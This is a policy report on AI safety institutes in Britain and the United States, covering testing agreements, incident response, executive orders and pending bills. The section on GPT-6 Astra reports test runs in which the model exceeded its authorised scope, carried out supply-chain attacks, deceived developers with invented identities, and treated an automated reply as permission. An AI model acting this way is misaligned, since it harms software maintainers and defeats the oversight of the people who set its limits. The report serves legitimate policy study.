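Aviation has most of what these cases lacked. In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. The board's investigators are separate from the regulator, and they can take the flight recorders and publish what they find. Under international rules, they investigate only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which gives crews more reason to talk. Regulators can also ground an aircraft type and set the conditions for its return, while Anthropic got no such conditions from Lutnick's letter. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, so an incident like the Medicare one would get attention even though nobody was hurt.

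The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. A crash is hard to miss, but no one noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. Regulators decide what a flight recorder must store, while an AI developer may decide which agent records to keep. If one aircraft type has a faulty part, airlines can usually fly another, but rival AI models may share the weakness that led a government to withdraw one of them. A full public account of a jailbreak may teach people to use it, so investigators would have to keep some findings confidential.

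Cybersecurity rules are closer in subject and speed. The EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Cyber agencies also get far more practice than a new AI unit would. In his *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Dan Jarvis said Britain's NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year. Building a second response service for computer intrusions would be wasteful, because agencies like the NCSC already know how to contain them.

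But rules of this kind mainly require the victim to report, because an attacker normally hides. When an AI agent goes rogue, its developer may know more than the victim and be willing to help, so both should have to report. Model flaws can also be harder to fix than software flaws. A patch often fixes a software flaw permanently, but experts told Herrera and Nolan that no known fix makes a model immune to jailbreaks. Officials therefore have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, as they did when they let Fable return.

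### Britain's National Agentic Security Unit

The £40 million unit in the October Budget would respond to incidents with rogue agents as well as investigate them, according to Professional Security. The government does not appear to have announced who will run the unit, when it will open, whether it can demand records, or how long the money has to last. If the money covers three years, the unit would have about £13 million a year, a fifth of AISI's existing budget.

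The unit follows a plan from earlier that month. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the NCSC and a government department would develop ways to respond to and contain agentic incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. The amendments may matter more than the money, because most frontier developers are headquartered abroad and, without a legal duty to report, the unit could learn of an incident as late as Australia did.

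Keeping the unit separate from AISI would also help. When AISI's test agents acted against real people in July, AISI investigated itself and published a candid account. An outside investigator would still be better placed to judge whether AISI should have switched on live monitoring before the test.

Other governments have bodies that cover parts of this work. Australia set up its taskforce in response to one incident, although the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Trump's June order provides for a clearinghouse for US agencies and companies to share information about software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse could pass on a flaw that an AI agent discovered, but its role doesn't include investigating why the agent looked for it.

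## How did the United Kingdom build its institute, and what has it achieved?

Britain founded AISI, the first government institute for testing frontier models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in a debate that it had tested more than 30 of them by December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). It has never had legal powers. There is good evidence that developers have repaired safeguards because of its findings and that other British officials act on them. But no developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI.

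### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce on large AI models that the government announced in April 2023. According to UK Parliament's transcript of a Lords hearing, a committee member told the minister, Viscount Camrose, that the taskforce had shifted towards safety and risk after it was set up. Camrose saw no conflict between this focus and economic growth, since people would have to trust AI before they adopted it.

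AISI's team grew quickly. In its first 11 weeks, up to early September, it recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge, along with an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By the end of October it had tripled its research capacity.

That month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI). He asked in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He had already put £100 million into the taskforce so that the government could learn to evaluate models itself. The institute's founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, also argued that governments had to understand AI better before they could regulate it well. Ministers chose to build expertise first and leave legislation for later, which is why AISI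 has skilled testers but cannot require companies to give it access to a model.

By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release. In May it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. By November, the companies that had worked with it on tests included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### How ministers designed it

Ministers put the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology instead of creating an independent agency. It could therefore start work without an Act of Parliament, and its scientists had a short route to ministers. But a later government could merge or close it just as easily. The department no longer exists, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes, and the AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. AISI survived that reorganisation and has now served three prime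 ministers from two parties.

AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and its research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Extra pay and loose nationality rules for technical staff made it possible to hire such people. Company founders already knew Hogarth, so he could approach them more easily than a career official could have.

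The institute got early access to models more through politics than through any procedure. Sunak invited the companies to Bletchley Park and asked for their cooperation in front of other world leaders. A company that had accepted the invitation would have found it awkward to refuse the institute's testers a few months later.

AISI also has unusually close links to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its former interim director came from GCHQ, the NCSC's parent organisation. Henry de Zoete had taken over as director by September 2026. Transformer finds that AISI has more influence across government than its US counterpart. These links are partly personal, so a prime minister less interested in AI could weaken them without announcing a change of policy.

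### The change of name

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to a Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine that Hogarth maintained the focus had been on security from the start.

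AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised what it saw as a larger shift by the government towards using frontier AI in defence. It took AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of this shift, and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

The institute's later work changed less than Kyle suggested in his speech. AISI has since published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people and how readily they flatter users, as well as much research on models that escape human control. It does not test for every harm that worries the public. The MP Anneliese Dodds complained that its pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images (Dodds, in *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI could not have blocked Grok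 even if it had foreseen the problem.

### Which weaknesses have developers fixed?

According to Transformer, the system cards (similar to model cards) for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. A listing shows that the developer took the finding seriously enough to publish it, but does not by itself show that the developer fixed the flaw before release.

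The clearest evidence of repairs comes from OpenAI. Between May and August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had access to prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal monitoring. LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, which summarises OpenAI's account, reports that AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, enforcing its policies more strictly and training its classifiers further. But it released GPT-5 during those months, so some repairs may have come after people were already using the model.

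Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* gives less detail. It says the collaboration began with consultations and grew to include access to models at several stages of development. Anthropic says the institutes' feedback helped it improve its security. Both developers have an interest in presenting the work as a success, although they have little reason to invent flaws in their own systems.

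Safeguards in general got stronger over the same period. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to hours over several model generations. AISI probably contributed to this, but the companies also employ their own testers, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The improvement may not last. In February 2026 AISI published an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

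### The report on GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026 and published a report on its behaviour on 28 September. The model worked on a security test in a simulation that involved no real systems, with a limit on which simulated systems it was supposed to attack. AISI wanted to know whether it would go beyond that limit and attempt a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people build into their products. OpenAI's classifiers against cyber misuse were off during the test.

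Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports worse results for the newer model.

| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | Asked for permission first? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | Never |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Never |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Often |

Astra invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Its requests for permission offered little protection, because it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

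AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside one. OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks. AISI added that developers may also need to isolate and monitor the model, and that both measures could become less reliable as models improve.

OpenAI knew of results like these when it released the model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, but that the launch announcement left them out. The announcement instead gave OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A customer who read only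 the announcement would have thought Astra was the safer model. The independent tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, though both sets of results may be accurate because the tests differed.

On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's full report came out 25 days after Astra's launch. Anyone deciding in those first weeks whether to let Astra work unsupervised had to find the warning in a long technical document.

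### Has it changed a release or a government decision?

Astra was released to customers despite AISI's findings. A developer may have held a model back for a few days to repair something without outsiders knowing. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, and that it used this access to identify risks in advance. Fable still reached the public with the weakness that Amazon's researchers found, and the American government, rather than the British, then forced it offline.

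AISI's effect on British officials is easier to see. The NCSC based its December 2026 advice on AISI's Zero Energy test, and the October plan for incidents with AI agents gives AISI a central role. On the day ministers announced the plan, AISI published the technical practices it most wants developers to adopt. Companies do not have to follow these practices, but officials can compare a company's conduct with them.

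Other claims of influence are too general to check. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, for example, promised that ministers would use AISI's findings to inform policy decisions, a promise that almost any decision could satisfy.

### Partner and examiner

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and since 2026 it has sometimes needed the US government's cooperation as well as the developer's. At a hearing in July, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Narayan that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). Narayan answered mainly with plans to secure chips and build up British suppliers, which might give the country more bargaining power in a few years. AISI began testing the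 latest models in October, after work with developers "and the US Government" (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

AISI also has no statutory power to publish what it learns if a developer objects. It has published unflattering results about Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently tolerate some criticism. But outsiders mostly cannot see what the access agreements say about publication, so they cannot tell whether AISI has ever softened or withheld a finding to keep its access for the next test.

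The institute has two jobs that can conflict. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists its purposes as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping leading developers strengthen their systems. An engineer who has spent three months helping a company repair a safeguard may find it hard to tell a minister that the safeguard is still inadequate. The industry likes the arrangement. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, a technology trade body, records that it had asked the government to give AISI more money. That may only mean that companies value competent testing, but it also suggests that they do not fear AISI's scrutiny.

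The new National AI Biosecurity Initiative also ties the government to AI companies financially. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, and Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research are partners. HM Treasury is putting in £165 million, of which £100 million will pay for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and for medical countermeasures against the most dangerous diseases.

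The pledge could exceed all the public money in the initiative, though a credit costs the company less to provide than its face value and the biosecurity lab can spend it only on that company's models. The lab is separate from AISI, so an unfavourable test result would not threaten AISI's own budget, but it might still put ministers in a difficult position. If AISI warned them that a new model from one of the two companies gave dangerous help with a virus, their government's biosecurity lab would be relying partly on credits from the same company. Ministers could reduce the conflict by publishing the terms of the credits and getting a written promise that the companies will not withdraw them over a test result.

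### The case for cooperation

One of ministers' two defences of the voluntary approach is that most regulation belongs at the point of use. Minister Feryal Clark, asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, replied that existing expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A medicines regulator, for instance, knows more than AISI about software that recommends a dose. This approach works well for a product with a known purpose, but it does not cover a model that escapes during training, before anyone has put it to use.

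The other defence is that expertise matters more than legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it had inspectors. The history supports his case for capable institutions, but it also supports his critics, because the inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none. In the government's announcement the same day, Narayan told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, a commitment they had already made at Seoul.

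AISI's own record is a better argument for cooperation. Developers have shown it unfinished safeguards and models with protections removed. In 2026 it also tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor the AI agents they run internally. A law could require a company to deliver a finished model on a fixed date, but it could not easily make engineers discuss an unfinished safeguard frankly. If AISI became a regulator, company lawyers would probably want to review what the engineers planned to say.

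### The missing bill

The Labour government that took office in 2024 planned to give AISI a legal footing. According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the government's AI bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The bill would have given a pledge made in Seoul legal force in Britain and protected AISI from sudden changes in political favour.

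The bill has not appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported still no movement on it under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 did not list a bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing the scale and seriousness of the threats AI systems pose to human rights.

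Individual members have tried to legislate without the government. In September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI able to cause serious damage to national security by overpowering or circumventing the human authorities responsible. The bill lacks government backing, and such bills rarely pass without it.

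In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI. Another peer, Lord Birt, wanted one regulator for cyber resilience across the economy, an idea the government has so far rejected. The government's own plans for the bill are tentative, as the Cabinet Office committed ministers only to "explore" stronger protections.

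MPs have also found AISI hard to question. In September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. A founding statute could require AISI to report to Parliament regularly.

The committee, by then renamed, published the most detailed proposal in November. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI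 would supply the technical evidence. The committee says the present system's weaknesses include having no legal powers to access models and no duty to report incidents.

Keeping the regulator separate would preserve some of AISI's working relationship with developers, since AISI's staff would not issue orders. But a company that knew AISI's findings could lead to a ban would still have reason to show AISI's testers less, so the bill would also have to specify what developers must hand over.

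Even then, a British law could bind a developer only as a condition of doing business in Britain, and it could not overrule the US government. If the US government forbade a company to share a new model, the regulator could refuse to allow that model on the British market. But AISI would still not have tested it, and an attacker abroad could use it against British networks.

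## What happened to the United States' testing centre?

The American counterpart of AISI has had three names and has tested frontier models under two presidents. In 2026 the White House removed its director, stopped its public reports and gave the main role in judging dangerous cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency (NSA). None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, because Congress had never established the centre in law.

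### From safety institute to security centre

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in NIST, which develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

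On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. The institute survived, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's emphasis changed too, as it had when Britain renamed its own institute four months earlier. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyber attacks. CAISI's tasks came to include testing foreign models as well as American ones.

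In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. With these agreements, the centre, which had about $15 million a year, had working relations with five of the leading US developers.

### Two directors in one year

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had led CAISI for four days in April 2026 when the White House asked him to resign. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

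In May White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the three new agreements. In June Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, described both instructions, citing unnamed sources. CAISI went on testing models for the government, and there is no report that it cancelled the agreements. But researchers and customers lost its public comparisons of what different models can do.

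Officials presented the halt as temporary. In August the White House announced that it had finished a framework for testing models, the main work under the order, but in November the centre was still not publishing. Members of Congress had been asking for an explanation since August.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the head of NIST has been acting director since then, and that there have been other departures. An acting director who already runs a large agency has little time to argue for a small centre in meetings about a model release.

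After an order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order gave the centre no new powers.

Two news reports that autumn described closer ties between CAISSI and the White House. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same plan at different stages. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, so it is not clear how far the move has gone.

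### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for the models' developers.

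A model whose cyber capabilities pass a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA's director and other defence officials. The departments had to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, on the work as a whole, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the commerce secretary or NIST's director on the threshold. CAISI does not appear in the order.

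For a developer that takes part, the process has four steps:

1. During development, the company asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model.
2. Officials assess the model against the classified benchmarks, and may share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate".
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
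4. The company and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order sets a maximum period of access but no minimum. A company could give officials a model four days before releasing it to partners and still comply. The order also does not specify what should happen if officials find a serious danger before that release.

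This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers in place. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable and Mythos offline. A developer can therefore decline the review, but officials may still use those powers against its model if they later decide it is dangerous.

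The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the period is too short. It also warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

CAISI's own agreements cover much of the same work, and some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group tasks the centre was already doing.

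| | CAISI's agreements | Review under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who judges | CAISI's evaluators | The NSA's director sets the threshold |
| Who learns the result | Developers and agencies, and sometimes the public until June 2026 | Developers "as appropriate" |
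| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes |

The two processes overlap in practice. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 a few weeks after Trump signed the order, and Reuters reported in October that the centre had a role in the administration's testing framework. But the order doesn't guarantee the centre a role, so a future national cyber director could exclude it without violating the order.

The order's other provisions require agencies to strengthen their networks and set up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and require the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order came with no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, did not specifically ask Congress to fund it in 2027.

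### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that the voluntary framework was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the tests' metrics or the date companies would start using the framework. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and no public version appears to have followed.

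Some version of the process was probably in use by then. According to reports from the same month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. But outsiders do not know which companies have joined, how long their reviews last or what happens after a bad result.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to pass or fail them, and an attacker could learn which capabilities the government fears most. These reasons do not apply to the procedure. The government could publish which office receives a model, how quickly it has to answer, who makes the final decision and how a company can object, without revealing any tests. It could also list the models that have been through the process. At present, a hospital choosing between two new models can find out whether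 either has been through it only if the developers announce it.

Secrecy also makes the government's conduct hard to check. If officials approve one company's model in five days and hold a rival's for 30, outsiders can't tell whether the second model was more dangerous or officials favoured the first company.

### Who oversees the Accord?

No government official appears to be responsible for monitoring whether the companies carry out the Accord. It leaves its controls to the companies, their auditors and their boards. Six weeks after the signing, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

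The Accord also makes CAISSI's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. One possible role is checking the auditors' work on a sample of models, but the centre would need the companies' consent and more staff.

The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If a public official convened the meetings and published the resulting standards, the companies would find it easier to show that they had met to improve safety and not to restrain competition.

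Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, leads it. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, in Trump's first term. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel agency. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. None of these people comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's AI testers work.

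Trump told the Force to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States continues to lead the world in AI. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do about them. Its members will consult consumers, public interest and religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies. They will also look at how companies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

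The Force's reported tasks do not include monitoring the Accord, although it could take that on. Ferguson's agency can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a signatory that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. It would have a much weaker case against a signatory whose audit was poor, because the Accord does not define a good audit. The review of incident reporting could be more useful in the short term. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the government's main problem was that it learned the facts late. The Force could propose a single contact point without waiting for Congress.

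The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination rather than conventional regulation. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that this is his main worry.

### Should a security agency or a civilian centre do the testing?

The strongest argument for the security agencies is that they already know methods of attack that hostile states use in secret. An NSA specialist can compare a model's attack with those methods, while a civilian tester may not know they exist. Security agencies also have cleared staff and protected computers, and presidents are used to acting on their warnings. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory reviews by the NSA, argues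 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government.

That argument applies more to private evaluators than to CAISI, whose agreements already allow classified tests with specialists from other agencies. CAISI's weakness was its standing in government, and the NSA would have been harder to leave out of the decision on Fable. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Fable days before the government forced the model offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

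Supporters of a civilian centre point out that it can publish its findings. Banks and hospitals can use them to protect themselves, and other researchers can check them. Testers also develop common methods by publishing their work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in a simple task such as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Airlines, travel sites and developers could adopt a standard for such tests only if it were public rather than classified.

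Companies may also be more open with a standards body than with the NSA, a spy agency with its own uses for a model that can break into computers. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the officials who judge whether a model is too dangerous may also be waiting to use it. They could be tempted to restrict everyone else's access while keeping their own, but a civilian tester has less reason to do either.

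OpenAI has argued for a stronger CAISI. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters in June that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. He is in a good position to know, but OpenAI also has an interest in a tester that cannot delay its products. David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

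Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to the shift towards security agencies. He told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The June order fits his description because its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. Giving dangerous medical advice, or helping a landlord discriminate against tenants, would not make a model a covered frontier model.

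The government could divide the work according to these strengths. CAISI would run the tests, with NSA specialists handling the classified parts, and would publish any results that would not help an attacker. Senior officials would decide how to respond. Most of this is possible under the existing agreements, but CAISI would still need a right to publish and a guaranteed place in the meetings where officials decide.

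### What closeness to the White House changes

A White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders were brought closer to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The events of June partly support that explanation, because several offices dealt with Anthropic at once and the testers had little say. People who welcome the change told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's AISI supports their view, since its influence across government probably owes something to its links with the prime minister.

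Critics fear that officials could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Political pressure could also harm a company. According to several accounts, the White House removed Burns partly because of its quarrel with Anthropic. If the centre now reported a serious danger in an Anthropic model, the company's supporters would suspect political motives even if the testers were right. A clean result for a company on better terms with Trump would raise the same suspicion. The centre can answer such suspicions only by showing its evidence, which it cannot do while the ban on publishing lasts.

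Moving the staff back to an ordinary reporting line in the Commerce Department would not be enough to protect them. The centre was formally under Lutnick when the White House removed its director, took down its announcement and stopped its reports. Britain's institute is also close to political power, but it publishes findings that embarrass the largest developers. Informal reporting may leave no record of who asked for a change to a test or a report. A written procedure for approving the centre's reports would do more for its independence than moving its staff.

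### The bill to write the centre into law

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a legal basis for the first time. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The committee amended its replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), before the vote, so some details may have changed.

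The bill would keep the centre in NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Testing would remain voluntary, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and expire after five years. It would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary. Fifteen is well short of the roughly 40 evaluators in the earlier staffing estimate, but it would cover the senior posts that are hardest to fill.

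Several clauses address what went wrong in 2026:

| Problem in 2026 | What the bill would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | Require a qualified director within three months | No fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
| The centre's findings had little effect on the Fable decision | Include the director in every White House process on AI policy, with a direct line to the National Security Council | Officials could still ignore the advice |
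| Officials stopped the public reports | Let the director publish evaluations | No duty to publish |
| Nobody checks voluntary promises | Have the centre assess whether companies adopt its voluntary standards | The Accord and the Seoul commitments are not mentioned |

A place in White House meetings may be the most valuable of these. It would not have guaranteed a different decision on Fable, but the person who understood the test results would have been there when officials discussed them. The right to publish is weaker than it looks, because the commerce secretary appoints the director and could choose someone who prefers to keep results private.

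Under the bill, the centre also could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These limits should encourage developers to share unfinished models and embarrassing test results. But if a company gave the centre its own data showing that a model helps with biological weapons, a regulator might have to find independent evidence of the danger before acting. The bill also does not make clear whether a result the centre obtains from a company's model counts as the company's information. If it does, the company could block publication.

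### Proposals to move it

Some lawmakers think the centre should not be in the Commerce Department. The department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. Transformer reports that members of the Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State departments. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could provide secure computing. But a move would take up the centre's small staff's time and might put off researchers who had not planned to work for a weapons laboratory.

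The Great American AI Act draft would have taken the centre out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and given it the added job of licensing private verifiers. H.R. 9363 allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study a transfer within the department.

Others would give the main role to a different body. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to check whether the models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January, would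 instead have NIST lead the testing. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Where things stood in December 2026

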